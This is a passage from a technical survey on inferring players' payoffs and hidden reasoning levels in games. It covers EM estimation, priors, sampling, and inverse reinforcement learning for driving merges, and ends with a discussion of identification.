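When the level is hidden, the gradient for one person is an average of the gradients at each level. Differentiating the logarithm of the sum over levels gives

∂log[Σ f(k)·Lₖ]/∂θ = Σ f(k)·(∂Lₖ/∂θ) / Σ f(h)·L_h.

Since ∂Lₖ/∂θ equals Lₖ·∂log Lₖ/∂θ, the right-hand side is

Σ r(k)·∂log Lₖ/∂θ.

The weights are the posterior probabilities r(k), not the population shares f(k). For the person who picked T five times, the gradient at θ = 3 is 0.94 if they are at level 1 and 0.36 if they are at level 2. The posterior probabilities of these levels are 0.13 and 0.87, so the correct average is 0.13 × 0.94 + 0.87 × 0.36, or 0.44. Equal weights would give 0.65.

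This identity is the basis of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for estimating models with hidden categories. It starts with a guess at the parameters and repeats two steps:

- *Expectation*: using the current parameters, compute each person's posterior probability of being at each level.
- *Maximisation*: hold those probabilities fixed, and choose new parameters to maximise Σ r(k)·[log f(k) + log Lₖ], summed over people and levels.

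The maximisation step treats each person as if they were split between the levels in known proportions. Each round either raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose 73 of 100 anonymous Row players picked T, with λ = 1 and levels 1 and 2 equally common, as before. Starting from θ = 3, the expectation step attributes 29.5 of the 73 choices of T to level-1 players and 43.5 to level-2 players. It attributes 22.1 of the 27 choices of B to level-1 players and 4.9 to level-2 players. The θ that best fits these counts is 2.67. The next round gives 2.61, and the estimate settles at 2.60, where the model predicts that exactly 73% of players pick T.

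If the level shares are also unknown, the maximisation step for quantal level-k can simply set each level's new share to the average of its posterior probability over all players. This does not work for quantal cognitive hierarchy, because the shares also determine what players at level 2 and above believe about others. Changing the shares therefore changes Lₖ as well, so the analyst has to search for the best shares numerically.

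### When the search is easy

If the log-likelihood is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, it has no lower peaks where a search for the maximum could get stuck. Several values of the payoffs may still share the maximum.

The log-likelihood is concave if payoffs are linear in the unknowns, λ is known, and all players are at the same known level with beliefs that do not depend on the unknowns. An example of a linear payoff is θ₁ times the player's own earnings plus θ₂ times the other player's earnings. The log-probability of a choice is then λ times the expected payoff of the chosen action, minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions. The first term is linear in the unknowns and the second is convex, so their difference is concave.

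Level-1 players meet the condition on beliefs because they expect uniform play. Level-2 Row players meet it if only Row's payoffs are unknown, because a level-1 Column player responds only to Column's payoffs. If the analyst is also estimating Column's payoffs, concavity can already fail at level 2. At level 3, it can fail even when Column's payoffs are known, because Row's beliefs depend on Row's own payoffs. In the coordination example, the log-likelihood of a level-3 player choosing T curves upwards around θ = 0.

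At level 1, the analyst can estimate θ without knowing λ. The log-odds in the example game are λθ/2 − λ, which is linear in λθ and λ, so the analyst can estimate those two quantities and divide the first by the second. At level 2, a shared λ also affects what Row expects Column to do, so this method no longer works.

Hidden levels are a more common obstacle. Even if the log-likelihood is concave at each level, the log of the likelihood summed over levels may not be. Suppose that one person plays the example game 100 times without feedback and picks T 73 times, and that levels 1 and 2 are equally likely beforehand. A level-1 player would pick T about 73% of the time if θ were 4.0, and a level-2 player would if θ were 1.4. The likelihood has equally high peaks at these two values, but at θ = 2.5, between them, it is less than 0.3% of its peak height. EM ends at 4.0 if it starts from 5, and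 at 1.4 if it starts from 1.

EM makes each step of the search easier. With the posterior probabilities fixed, the maximisation step maximises a sum of the log-likelihoods of the separate levels. If nobody is above level 2 and the other conditions hold, each of these log-likelihoods is concave, so their sum is too, and any local maximum of the sum is global. EM as a whole may still converge to a local maximum that is not global.

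The usual precaution is to start the search from many points. In *Behavioral Game Theoretic Models*, an earlier study of the same family of models, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2012) ran every fit from 500 random starting points and kept the best result. They used the Nelder-Mead method, which compares likelihood values and needs no gradient. This method is practical for a handful of behaviour parameters but becomes slow with dozens of unknown payoffs, where the recursion for the gradient is most useful.

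### Priors

Maximum likelihood can also give an infinite estimate. If all the observed choices are T, a higher θ always fits better. A Bayesian analyst avoids this with a prior, a probability distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data. The posterior distribution is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. A normal prior on θ rules out infinite estimates, and if the log-likelihood is concave, the log-posterior is too.

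Wright and Leyton-Brown used flat priors, which treat all values of a parameter as equally plausible. A flat prior does not work for payoffs if some players are at level 0 and choose uniformly. Those players can account for any number of B's, so the likelihood does not approach zero as θ grows. With 73 of 100 people choosing T, λ = 1 and τ = 1.12, Poisson-QCH makes the data only about 38 times less likely at an infinite θ than at the best estimate of 4.4. The area under the likelihood curve is therefore infinite, and a flat prior gives no posterior distribution. Precision has no upper limit either, so the same objection applies in principle to their flat prior on precision, but it made no practical difference because, with thousands of choices, the likelihood at very high precisions was negligible.

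The analyst also needs a prior or a fixed value for λ, because choices alone do not separate λ from the scale of the payoffs. Experiments with known payoffs are the natural source, but the estimates they give depend on the model. For quantal level-k, the median estimate of level-1 precision was 3.1 per expected cent in the 2012 study, which used 3,600 choices from nine experiments, and 0.16 in the later study. The estimate for quantal cognitive hierarchy was about 0.20 in both studies, although the 2012 figure comes from a version that estimates each level's share separately. On this evidence, a prior for λ is much safer with quantal cognitive hierarchy than with quantal level-k.

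Gao and Pfeffer (2012), in *Learning Game Representations from Data Using Rationality Constraints*, use the behaviour model somewhat like a prior. In their example, a farmer who wants to sell fruit at a market can see the other sellers' prices and numbers of customers, but knows only roughly how much they earn. The method estimates payoffs and strategies together and penalises combinations far from a quantal response equilibrium. The penalty guides the estimates when there is little data, but the observations outweigh it as more data are added. The method has no levels and takes λ as known, but an analyst could penalise departures from a model with levels in the same way.

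Another response to weak data is to report every payoff that fits, not just one. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) works out how fast an observer can learn this set from players' actions. It assumes the players are in an exact or approximate Nash equilibrium, so its results do not carry over directly to players with hidden levels.

### Sampling and its cost

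With one unknown parameter, the analyst can compute the posterior at every point on a fine grid. Wright and Leyton-Brown did this for the noise-free Poisson cognitive hierarchy, using values of τ from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01. They calculated in 2012 that an equally fine grid for the five parameters of quantal level-k would need about 5 trillion points.

They drew random samples from the posterior instead. In 2012 they used annealed importance sampling, which draws a point from a simple distribution and moves it through a series of distributions (200 in their case) that get steadily closer to the posterior. Points drawn this way are independent of one another, which helps when the posterior has several peaks, as it did for quantal level-k. The posterior for quantal cognitive hierarchy with a top level of 3 was smooth and appeared to have only one peak.

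The later study used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which samples more often from regions of the parameter space where the posterior is higher. Each model was run with four chains of 220,000 steps, and the first 20,000 steps of each chain were discarded. A single model typically took about 200 hours of processor time, even though the payoffs were known. Most of the computation in evaluating these models goes into expected payoffs, which the analyst has to recompute whenever a candidate value of θ changes the game.

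Wright and Leyton-Brown also tested the sampler on choices simulated from a quantal level-k model with known parameters. For each of the five parameters, the 95% interval contained the true value in at least 93 of 100 repetitions. An analyst can run the same check with hidden payoffs by simulating players with a known θ. This would reveal errors in the computation but not in the behaviour model, since the simulated players follow the model exactly.

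### Iterative population learning

Xu, Cheng and Chen (2023), in *Improving Quantal Cognitive Hierarchy Model Through Iterative Population Learning*, estimate hidden levels with a procedure that resembles EM. They call it QCH-IPL. It drops the assumption that levels follow a Poisson distribution and repeats these steps:

1. Using the current level shares (random ones at the start), compute the mixed strategy of each level.
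2. For each person, find the mix of these strategies that is closest to the person's observed choice frequencies, measured by squared error.
3. Average the weights in these mixes over all the people to get new level shares.
4. Stop if the shares have barely changed, and otherwise return to step 1.

They tested it on laboratory data that Östling and colleagues had collected for the lowest-unique-positive-integer game. Everyone picks a whole number from 1 to 99, and the person with the lowest number that nobody else picked wins $7. Participants played 49 rounds and learned the winning number after each. Xu and colleagues divided the rounds into seven "weeks" of seven rounds and fitted each week separately.

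QCH-IPL came closer to the observed choices than Poisson-QCH in every week. Its average Wasserstein distance from the observed distribution was 0.71, compared with 1.33 for Poisson-QCH and 1.41 for equilibrium. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the observed distribution. But QCH-IPL learned its level shares from the same choices on which Xu and colleagues scored it, while Poisson-QCH took its average level from a Swedish national lottery with similar rules and fitted only λ to the laboratory data. The comparison therefore does not show that QCH-IPL would predict new choices better.

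The individual estimates are hard to interpret as steps of reasoning. In the first week, most of the 152 participants had mean levels between 1 and 4. By the third week most were above 10, and by the seventh most had fallen again. One participant went from 1.7 to 18.0, then down to 6.3. Each weekly estimate rests on only seven choices among 99 numbers, and the model doesn't account for participants learning from past winners. A few participants had stable estimates, including one who stayed at or near level 0 throughout.

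In step 2, the method uses squared error where EM uses posterior probabilities. The weights describe a person who mixes the strategies of several levels, not the analyst's uncertainty about one fixed level. The procedure does not maximise a single quantity, so it lacks EM's guarantee that each round is at least as good as the one before. Xu and colleagues prove that a stable set of shares exists, but they need extra restrictions to show that the procedure reaches it from any starting point. They also took the payoffs as known, so an analyst who wants to infer them would have to add a step that re-estimates θ in every round.

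### Unknown profits and hidden levels together

Economists have estimated payoffs and levels jointly outside the laboratory. Goldfarb and Xiao (2010), in *Who thinks about the competition?*, studied 96 telephone companies deciding which of 234 mid-sized US cities to enter in 1998, soon after Congress had opened local telephone markets to competition. The data show where each company was licensed and where it entered, but not what it expected to earn. Goldfarb and Xiao modelled the expected profit from entering a city as

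β₀ + β·(features of the city) + ψ·(expected number of competitors) + city effect + noise.

All the companies know the city effect, but the researchers do not. Each company also knows its own noise but not its competitors'. The unknown payoff parameters are the β's and ψ. Level-0 companies ignore competitors and enter if the city would be profitable without any, and higher-level companies have cognitive hierarchy beliefs. The levels follow a Poisson distribution whose mean depends on characteristics of the company and its manager, such as the manager's experience and education.

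The noise is normal rather than logit, and its standard deviation is fixed at 1, which sets the unit of profit as fixing λ would. Goldfarb and Xiao summed over the levels and approximated the city effect with 20 random draws. To keep the computation manageable, they let a company draw a new level in each city, although their data linked each company's decisions across cities. They estimated that each additional expected competitor reduced expected profit by 0.66 standard deviations of the noise, and that the average level was 2.59.

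The estimates of payoffs and levels depend on each other. Companies might enter a crowded market less often because competition hurts profits a lot, or because they are good at predicting competition. Goldfarb and Xiao separate these explanations partly by how much companies' decisions differ within a city. In their model, level-0 companies enter readily and level-1 companies rarely do, so decisions vary more when levels are low.

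They also assume that managers' experience and education affect profits only by improving predictions about competitors. In support, they found that among companies that had entered a market, those with more experienced or better-educated managers were no more likely to survive. Across all the companies, those with higher estimated levels were more likely to still be in business in 2002. This is some evidence that the estimated levels reflect real differences between companies, but it does not test the estimated payoffs. Goldfarb and Xiao had no data on profits in each city, so they could not check the estimated β's and ψ.

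## Reward learning in games with many steps

Goldfarb and Xiao treated a company's entry into a city as a single decision. A driver merging into a busy lane makes a new decision every fraction of a second, and each one changes what that driver and others can do next. A Markov game describes such situations using a state, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. At each step, every player picks an action, the actions together determine the next state, and each player receives a reward that depends on the state. Each player tries to maximise the sum of their own rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ. The analyst sees trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and wants to infer each player's reward function.

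### A plan for each level

In a one-shot game, a player needs a belief about only one choice by the opponent, but in a Markov game the player needs a belief about how the opponent will act in every state that might arise. This belief describes the opponent's policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Levels make this problem manageable because a level-k player expects the opponent to follow the level-(k − 1) policy. With that policy fixed, the opponent is part of the environment, and the player faces a single-agent planning problem. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating other players this way is exact when their policies are fixed and fails when they are learning at the same time. Level-k models keep these policies fixed, because the analyst finishes each level's policy before starting on the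 next.

Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, use this idea to learn rewards from driving data. Once they have chosen a level-0 policy, they calculate the value of each action a in each state s, for each player and level:

Qₖ(s, a) = E[R(s′) + γ·max Qₖ(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the player's own next actions a′, and the expectation is over the opponent's action, which the player expects to be drawn from the level-(k − 1) policy. Since Qₖ appears on both sides, the analyst solves for it by value iteration, starting with rough values and applying the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. Applying the logit rule with Qₖ(s, a) in place of the expected payoff then gives the player's policy.

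If the players' levels are known, the likelihood of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the observed actions over all steps and players. The rules for how actions change the state do not depend on the rewards, so they do not affect the estimate.

Because the planning formula uses a maximum, players plan as if they will always choose the best action later, even though the logit rule makes their actual choices noisy at every step. They therefore expect mistakes from their opponents but not from themselves.

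Suppose that a level-1 Row player can either take a sure payoff of 1.4 or play the example game, with θ = 3, λ = 1 and no discounting. In the game, T is worth 1.5 to this player and B is worth 1. A player who expects to pick the better action values the game at 1.5 and chooses to play it with probability 0.52. But this player will pick T only 62% of the time and earn 1.31 on average. A player who foresaw this would choose to play with probability 0.48.

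The usual logit models of one person planning ahead give a third answer because they treat the randomness as part of what the person values. Having a choice between two options is then worth more than the better option alone. The game is worth ln(e^1.5 + e^1), or 1.97, and the person goes on with probability 0.64. An analyst would infer different payoffs from how often people go on, depending on which assumption the analyst made.

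### The level-0 driver

Uniform random choice, the usual level-0 rule in one-shot games, is unrealistic for driving. The level-0 drivers of Tian and colleagues instead treat other cars as stationary objects and maximise their immediate reward. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (Dai, Bae and Isele, 2023) also has level-0 drivers treat all other cars as static obstacles. *Act to Reason* (2021) describes level-0 drivers more generally as non-strategic agents who follow a set of rules, with or without randomness.

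In driving models, the level-0 rule determines how higher-level drivers behave. If level-0 drivers do not allow for other cars' movements, a level-1 driver has reason to be cautious, and a level-2 driver, who expects caution, can be bolder. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) reverses this pattern. Its level-0 player is a follower who accommodates the other player's next move. Level-1 players therefore expect others to yield and behave aggressively, while level-2 players expect aggression and hold back. A level-2 estimate from one study can thus describe the same driving style as a level-1 estimate from another.

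The follower rule also makes the probability of each action depend on what the other player is about to do, which nobody can see when both move at once. No real player could follow the rule, though it works as a description of what level-1 players expect.

Both rules depend on the unknown rewards, so changing a reward changes level-0 behaviour as well as the higher levels' responses to it. The same is true of the payoff-based rules for one-shot games.

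### Learning the rewards step by step

Tian and colleagues assume that a driver's reward is a weighted sum of three features, and the weights are what they want to learn:

- *Progress* increases with the square of the car's speed and with the square of the distance it has covered towards its target lane.
- *Comfort* is the square of the car's acceleration, as a proportion of the maximum. As defined, it is larger for rougher driving, so a liking for smoothness corresponds to a negative weight.
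- *Safety* increases with the distance from each obstacle, up to a fixed safe distance.

The two drivers have separate weights. The method starts with a guess at all of them and then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the policy of each driver at each level, and how it would change with each weight.
2. For each recorded interaction, give every level the same initial probability, and update each driver's level after every action by Bayes' rule.
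3. Calculate the log-likelihood of the interaction at each combination of levels, and average these using the probabilities from step 2.
4. Adjust the weights in the direction that increases the total most steeply.

Step 1 takes most of the computation. The state in the driving game combines 50 × 4 × 50 × 5 × 5 possible values, or 250,000 states, and each level of each driver needs its own plan. The derivatives are computed recursively from lower levels to higher ones, as in a one-shot game, but they also have to account for future rewards. The maximum in the planning formula has no derivative where two actions are equally good, so Tian and colleagues replace it with (Σ Q^κ)^(1/κ), an approximation that requires positive values. For two actions worth 2 and 3, this gives 3.005 when κ = 10, and it approaches 3 as κ grows.

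The method also assumes that the drivers know each other's rewards. A level-k driver predicts the other driver's level-(k − 1) policy using that driver's actual reward weights, which only the analyst has to infer. Two strangers meeting at a merge have no obvious way of knowing these weights.

### An objective that favours certainty about levels

The average in step 3 differs from the likelihood described in the previous section. That likelihood, also called the marginal likelihood, is L = Σ f(k)·Lₖ for one player in one interaction, where f(k) is again the prior probability of level k and Lₖ the probability of the player's actions at that level. Tian and colleagues do not maximise log L. As an approximation, they maximise

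J = Σ r(k)·log Lₖ, where r(k) is the posterior probability of level k.

By Bayes' rule, Lₖ = L·r(k)/f(k). Substituting this into J gives

J = log L + Σ r(k)·log[r(k)/f(k)].

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how much the actions have changed the analyst's beliefs about the player's level. It is zero if the actions provide no information about the level. If all levels were equally likely beforehand, its maximum is the logarithm of the number of levels, reached when the level looks certain. J therefore favours rewards that make the levels look certain, even if those rewards make the observed actions somewhat less likely.

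The earlier example of 100 anonymous Row players at levels 1 and 2 shows the effect. The marginal likelihood was highest at θ = 2.60, but J is highest at about θ = 3.0, where the model predicts that 77% of players pick T, although 73% did. Moving from 2.60 to 3.0 reduces the log-likelihood by 0.4 but increases the divergence by 0.9, because a choice of B becomes stronger evidence that the player is at level 1. Observing more players would not correct the error, since both terms grow in proportion to the number of players.

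Observing each player for longer would reduce the error. If the actions make every player's level obvious whatever the rewards are, the divergence is close to its maximum for all rewards, so it barely affects the estimate. The error in the driving study may therefore be small, but nobody has measured it.

Tian and colleagues differentiate r(k) along with the rest of J, which adds a term to the gradient that pulls the estimate towards rewards that make the levels look certain. The analyst can remove this term by holding r(k) fixed while differentiating, as in expectation-maximisation. The result is then exactly the gradient of log L.

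The 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues avoids this problem. At each step, it averages the action probabilities over the levels, weighting each level by its probability given the earlier actions, and only then takes the logarithm. These logarithms sum to log L. For example, when θ = 3, a player equally likely to be at level 1 or 2 picks T with probability 0.77. After seeing this, the analyst expects T again with probability 0.80. The product, 0.61, equals the average of the two levels' probabilities of picking T twice.

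### Simulated players and real merges

Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated players in two games. In a version of Pac-Man, one player collects dots and the other, a ghost, tries to stop it. In a driving game, a car merges into a lane that another car already occupies. They chose the reward weights by hand and generated 30 interactions in each game. The learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones, and the likelihood approached its value under the true model.

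The simulated players followed the same quantal level-k model that the method assumes, so the test shows that the algorithm can recover rewards when its assumptions hold, including in a game where players have opposing interests. Tian and colleagues describe the comparison with other methods on these data as mainly a sanity check.

They then used recordings of a forced merge from INTERACTION, a public collection of traffic data, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. They compared their method with two others that use the same reward features:

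- The fixed-depth method assumes that every driver reasons exactly one step about the other.
- The leader-follower method learns each driver's rewards separately. It treats the other car's actual trajectory as known in advance, so the driver plans around it as a follower would.

Each method regenerated the test interactions from its learned rewards and its own model of how drivers interact. Trajectory error is the average distance between the regenerated and real trajectories, and decision accuracy is the proportion of correct predictions about whether drivers yield.

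| Method | Trajectory error | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal level-k with hidden levels | 10.86 | 0.93 |
| Fixed depth of one | 17.38 | 0.73 |
| Leader-follower | 24.02 | 0.60 |

The differences are large, but the test set is small. If each interaction counts once, the accuracies correspond to 14, 11 and 9 correct out of 15, and a gap of three interactions could easily be due to chance.

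One test interaction shows how the other methods go wrong. Both drivers accelerated at first, then the merging driver slowed slightly. When the other driver slowed too, the merging driver accelerated and merged. The fixed-depth method produced a deadlock in which both cars tried to yield. The leader-follower method had the merging car give way, because each simulated driver accommodated the other's real trajectory. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose a complicated interaction as their example.

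The three methods also inferred different preferences from the same recordings. The method with hidden levels gave the merging driver weights that balanced progress, comfort and safety, and gave the driver already in the lane weights that favoured progress and comfort. The fixed-depth method gave both drivers weights that favoured safety and comfort. The leader-follower method's weights for the driver already in the lane depended on the random starting point, and favoured safety in some runs and progress in others.

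Tian and colleagues find their result intuitive, since drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. But nobody knows these drivers' true rewards. The test measures how well the rewards and the interaction model work together, so a good interaction model could compensate for poor reward estimates.

Later evidence supports part of their objection to fixed roles. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured when cars changed speed in six traffic datasets. Among 225 merges in the INTERACTION dataset, the two cars changed speed at almost the same time in 59% and one after the other in 37%. When one car changed speed first, the order stayed stable 87% of the time. A fixed order therefore fits about a third of these merges, so it shouldn't be dismissed, but it can't be assumed for every pair of cars.

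These measurements concern timing and don't show how drivers reason. Going first also did not always mean leading. Across the six collections, Li and colleagues found a measurable response by the second car after the first changed speed in only about 41% of the cases they could assess.

### Adding attitudes to risk

The 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues also estimates how players treat probabilities. It replaces expected reward with cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. If p is the chance of the better of two outcomes, its weight is

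w(p) = p^c / [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c).

With c = 1, the weight equals the probability. The simulations use c = 0.5, which gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.20 and a 90% chance a weight of 0.59. The model also raises values to the power of 0.7, so an extra unit of reward matters less when the player already has a lot.

In the test, two simulated people had to leave a room of 25 grid squares through different doors without hitting obstacles or each other. The method had to learn from 100 pairs of trajectories how much each person valued each square, the parameter c for each person, and their levels, which went no higher than 2. It identified one person's level correctly in 86% of the trajectories and the other's in 92%.

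Tian and colleagues compared their method with a leader-follower method that ignored both levels and attitudes to risk. The correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.87 for one person and 0.89 for the other with their method, and 0.62 and 0.46 with the leader-follower method. The comparison does not separate the benefit of modelling levels from that of modelling risk, and the data again came from the model that their method assumes.

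Using prospect theory to model risk changed behaviour differently at different levels. Two level-1 players each expected the other to yield, and they often collided. With prospect theory, they were less confident that the other would yield, so they collided less. Level-2 players instead overestimated the small chance that the other would yield, became bolder, and succeeded less often. An analyst who ignored risk could therefore mistake distorted probabilities for a different level.

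The method requires all rewards to be at least 1, so the model cannot represent loss aversion, a central part of prospect theory. The proof that the gradient calculation converges also requires the rewards to lie within a narrow range. For example, if the smallest reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, no reward can exceed about 1.6.

### Probing another driver's intentions

Unlike an analyst working from a fixed set of recordings, a self-driving car can choose actions that reveal more about other drivers. Dai and colleagues built a planner that treats each nearby driver's level and precision as hidden and updates its beliefs about them as it drives. The planner can move the car half a metre towards the target lane to signal an intention to merge and observe how other drivers respond.

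To encourage informative actions, the planner adds a bonus to the car's reward in proportion to the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the other driver's level. If level 1 and level 2 are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If new evidence changes the probabilities to 0.87 and 0.13, the entropy falls to 0.39. The bonus favours actions to which level-1 and level-2 drivers would react differently.

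In simulations with one other driver, the planner gave the correct level a probability above one half in 85% to 87.5% of runs with the bonus and in about 81% without it. With two other drivers, the bonus helped by only three to five percentage points.

The bonus also improved driving in a more realistic simulator, where the other cars did not follow a quantal level-k model. With six other cars, the average time to merge fell from 12.6 to 10.2 seconds and the collision rate fell from 12% to 8%. A more cautious planner that predicts other cars' paths with a neural network took 31.5 seconds. It collided in 4% of runs but failed to merge in time in 16%, while the planner with the bonus failed to merge in time in 6%. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so a four-point difference in collision rate is only two collisions.

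Dai and colleagues specified the rewards in advance and learned only levels and precision. A learner could in principle use the same approach to help infer rewards, by choosing actions that drivers with different rewards would respond to differently. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) takes a step in this direction by having a learner play a Markov game with an expert and recover the expert's reward function from the resulting trajectories.

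### Why not quantal cognitive hierarchy?

In their two papers, Tian and colleagues justify using quantal level-k by citing the 2017 comparison by Wright and Leyton-Brown, which they read as showing that quantal level-k is the best available model. But Wright and Leyton-Brown recommended Poisson-QCH, in which players expect a mix of all lower levels, while the drivers in both papers expect only the level just below their own. Tian and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that their method could be extended to quantal cognitive hierarchy, and leave this to future work.

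The two kinds of belief differed only slightly in accuracy in one-shot games, and how they compare on the road is unknown.

Mixed beliefs are also harder to use in a Markov game. A level-2 player who thinks the opponent may be at level 0 or level 1 can learn which by watching them play. To plan properly, the player has to consider how those beliefs will change, so the beliefs become part of the state and the planning problem becomes much larger. An analyst could avoid this by assuming that players expect the opponent's level to be redrawn at every step. Planning is then no harder than in quantal level-k, but the players never learn anything about their opponent.

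Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, studied pursuit games in which the pursuers did not know the evader's level but had a ready-made response to each one. Pursuers who learned to select responses by the resulting reward often chose one designed for a level other than the evader's, and they did better than pursuers who estimated the evader's level and used the matching response.

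A merging driver may face the same problem. If the other car will probably yield but might not, merging is the best response to the other driver's most likely level, but waiting may be better because a crash is so much worse than a short delay. An analyst who assumes that drivers are certain about each other's level could mistake this sensible caution for a strong preference for safety.

### Relaxing the other assumptions

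Most later driving models that use reasoning levels do not learn rewards. *CHARMS* (2025) still assumes that each driver expects the others to be exactly one level lower. *ReWAM* (2026) learns the responses at each level directly from demonstrations. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) computes policies up to level 5 for a person and a robot that share control of a system. Researchers who learn drivers' rewards often use equilibrium models instead. For example, *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) uses a quantal response equilibrium to infer rewards from cut-ins.

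In *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025) drop the assumption that players know each other's rewards. They infer both what each player wants and what each player thinks the others want. In one example with two cars, a driver wants to change lanes, but both cars get stuck because each driver is wrong about the other's intended lane. An analyst who assumed that the drivers knew each other's goals would conclude that both wanted to stay where they were.

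"Level-2" here refers to beliefs about goals, not to steps of reasoning. Each driver plays a Nash equilibrium of the game they imagine, without logit noise. Khan and colleagues also prove that the estimation problem is not convex even in simple games, so a search can end at a local optimum. *DIML* (2026) mentions another method, by Wu and colleagues, that also allows for players who initially do not know each other's goals.

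A further assumption is that a driver's level stays the same throughout an interaction. Tian and colleagues noticed that this was doubtful in their data, where drivers sometimes seemed to compete for the upper hand in the first moments of a merge. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) learn one reward function and a different kind of depth, the number of steps ahead a person plans, which varies with the situation.

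On new episodes of a road-crossing game, a reward-learning method that allows for limited foresight predicted 65% of people's actions correctly, compared with 55% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. In a game about overtaking on a highway, it predicted 72%, compared with 63% for the standard method. The method treats other road users as part of the environment, so it has no levels of reasoning about them. But the results also cast doubt on quantal level-k planning, which assumes unlimited foresight at every level above 0. A driver who pulls into a gap that is about to close may have misjudged the other driver or not looked far enough ahead.

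Value iteration over a finite list of states is also limiting, because real positions and speeds are continuous. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both the list and the need to know how actions change the state. For each action, the method learns the total amount of each reward feature that the player can expect to follow. Multiplying these totals by the player's reward weights and summing the results gives the action's value, and the logit rule converts these values into choice probabilities.

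The player's belief about the others enters this calculation separately from the rewards. If the belief equals the others' actual noisy policies, the model is a quantal response equilibrium, and if it equals their level-(k − 1) policies, the model is quantal level-k. In practice, Zhang and colleagues assume that players' beliefs match the others' observed behaviour, and leave the joint inference of beliefs and rewards to future work.

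The method recovered rewards well in one simulated game with continuous actions (a correlation of 0.83 with the true rewards). In the two others, the correlation ranged from 0.34 to 0.72. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to five pairs of mice that had to reach the same place together to earn a reward. The mice that usually followed seemed to value being close to their partner more than the leaders did. This conclusion depends on the assumption that both mice predicted each other accurately. A follower might instead have stayed close because it could not tell where the leader was going.

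No published method yet appears to learn rewards in a Markov game from players who have quantal cognitive hierarchy beliefs.

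## Which payoffs and levels the data can identify

Data identify a parameter if an unlimited amount would determine its value. More data reduce sampling error but cannot distinguish between two values that predict exactly the same choices. In the example game, this problem arises whenever the analyst does not know Row's level.

If 73% of Row players pick T and λ = 1, the log-odds of T are about 1. Setting qθ − 2(1 − q) equal to 1 and rearranging gives

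θ = 3/q − 2.

The choices therefore determine the relation between the payoff θ and the belief q, but not the value of either. If Row is a level-1 player, Row expects L with probability q = 0.50, and θ is 4. If Row is a level-2 player in quantal level-k, q is 0.88 and θ is 1.41. If Row is a level-2 player in quantal cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.12, q is 0.70 and θ is 2.28. More choices from the same game would not rule out any of these three values of θ.

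### Swapping the other player's payoffs

Suppose the analyst also observes a second version of the game, in which Column gets 1 for L and 3 for R instead of the reverse. Row's payoffs stay the same, so any change in Row's behaviour must come from a change in what Row expects Column to do.

| Row player | θ implied by 73% | Belief in L, original | Belief in L, swapped | P(T), swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
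| Level 1 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Level 2, quantal level-k | 1.41 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Level 2, quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2.28 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The three players behave identically in the original game but clearly differ in the swapped one. If 33% of Row players now pick T, the analyst can rule out the first two rows of the table and choose a θ of 2.28.

The general principle is to vary something that changes a player's beliefs about the other player but not the player's own payoffs. Economists call the assumption that such a variable exists an exclusion restriction. *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types* (2016) traces its use in games of this kind to work by Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler and by Tamer in 2003. An experimenter can create the variation by rewriting the payoff table. Outside the laboratory, it has to come from something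 like the wage costs of a firm's rival, which affect what the rival does but not what a given sale is worth to the firm.

Two versions of the game are enough here because all players in any given row of the table have the same level. If levels are mixed, the same two frequencies have more than one explanation. In quantal level-k, a population with 60% of players at level 2 and 40% at level 1, all with θ = 2.32, also picks T 73% of the time in the original game and 33% in the swapped one. This explanation changes the inferred levels but hardly changes the inferred θ.

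Following the same people through both games would help. If everyone is at level 2 of the cognitive hierarchy, 24% should pick T both times. In the mixed population, 21% should, because the chance that someone who picked T in the first game picks it again depends on their level. Detecting a difference that small would take about a thousand people, so adding a third version of the game may be cheaper than recruiting that many. Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021), in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, describe general results of this kind by Kasahara and Shimotsu, showing that the share of each hidden type and its choice probabilities can be recovered if the data follow the same firms or markets for long enough and observed conditions vary enough.

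### Beliefs without a theory of levels

The table depends heavily on the levels, which specify what each player believes in each version of the game. Without them, every new version adds one equation and one unknown belief, so the unknowns always outnumber the equations.

In *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016) work out how much an analyst can still learn without assuming anything about how beliefs arise or how the value people put on money depends on the amount. They consider a set of games in which the row player's money payoffs stay the same and the column player's vary.

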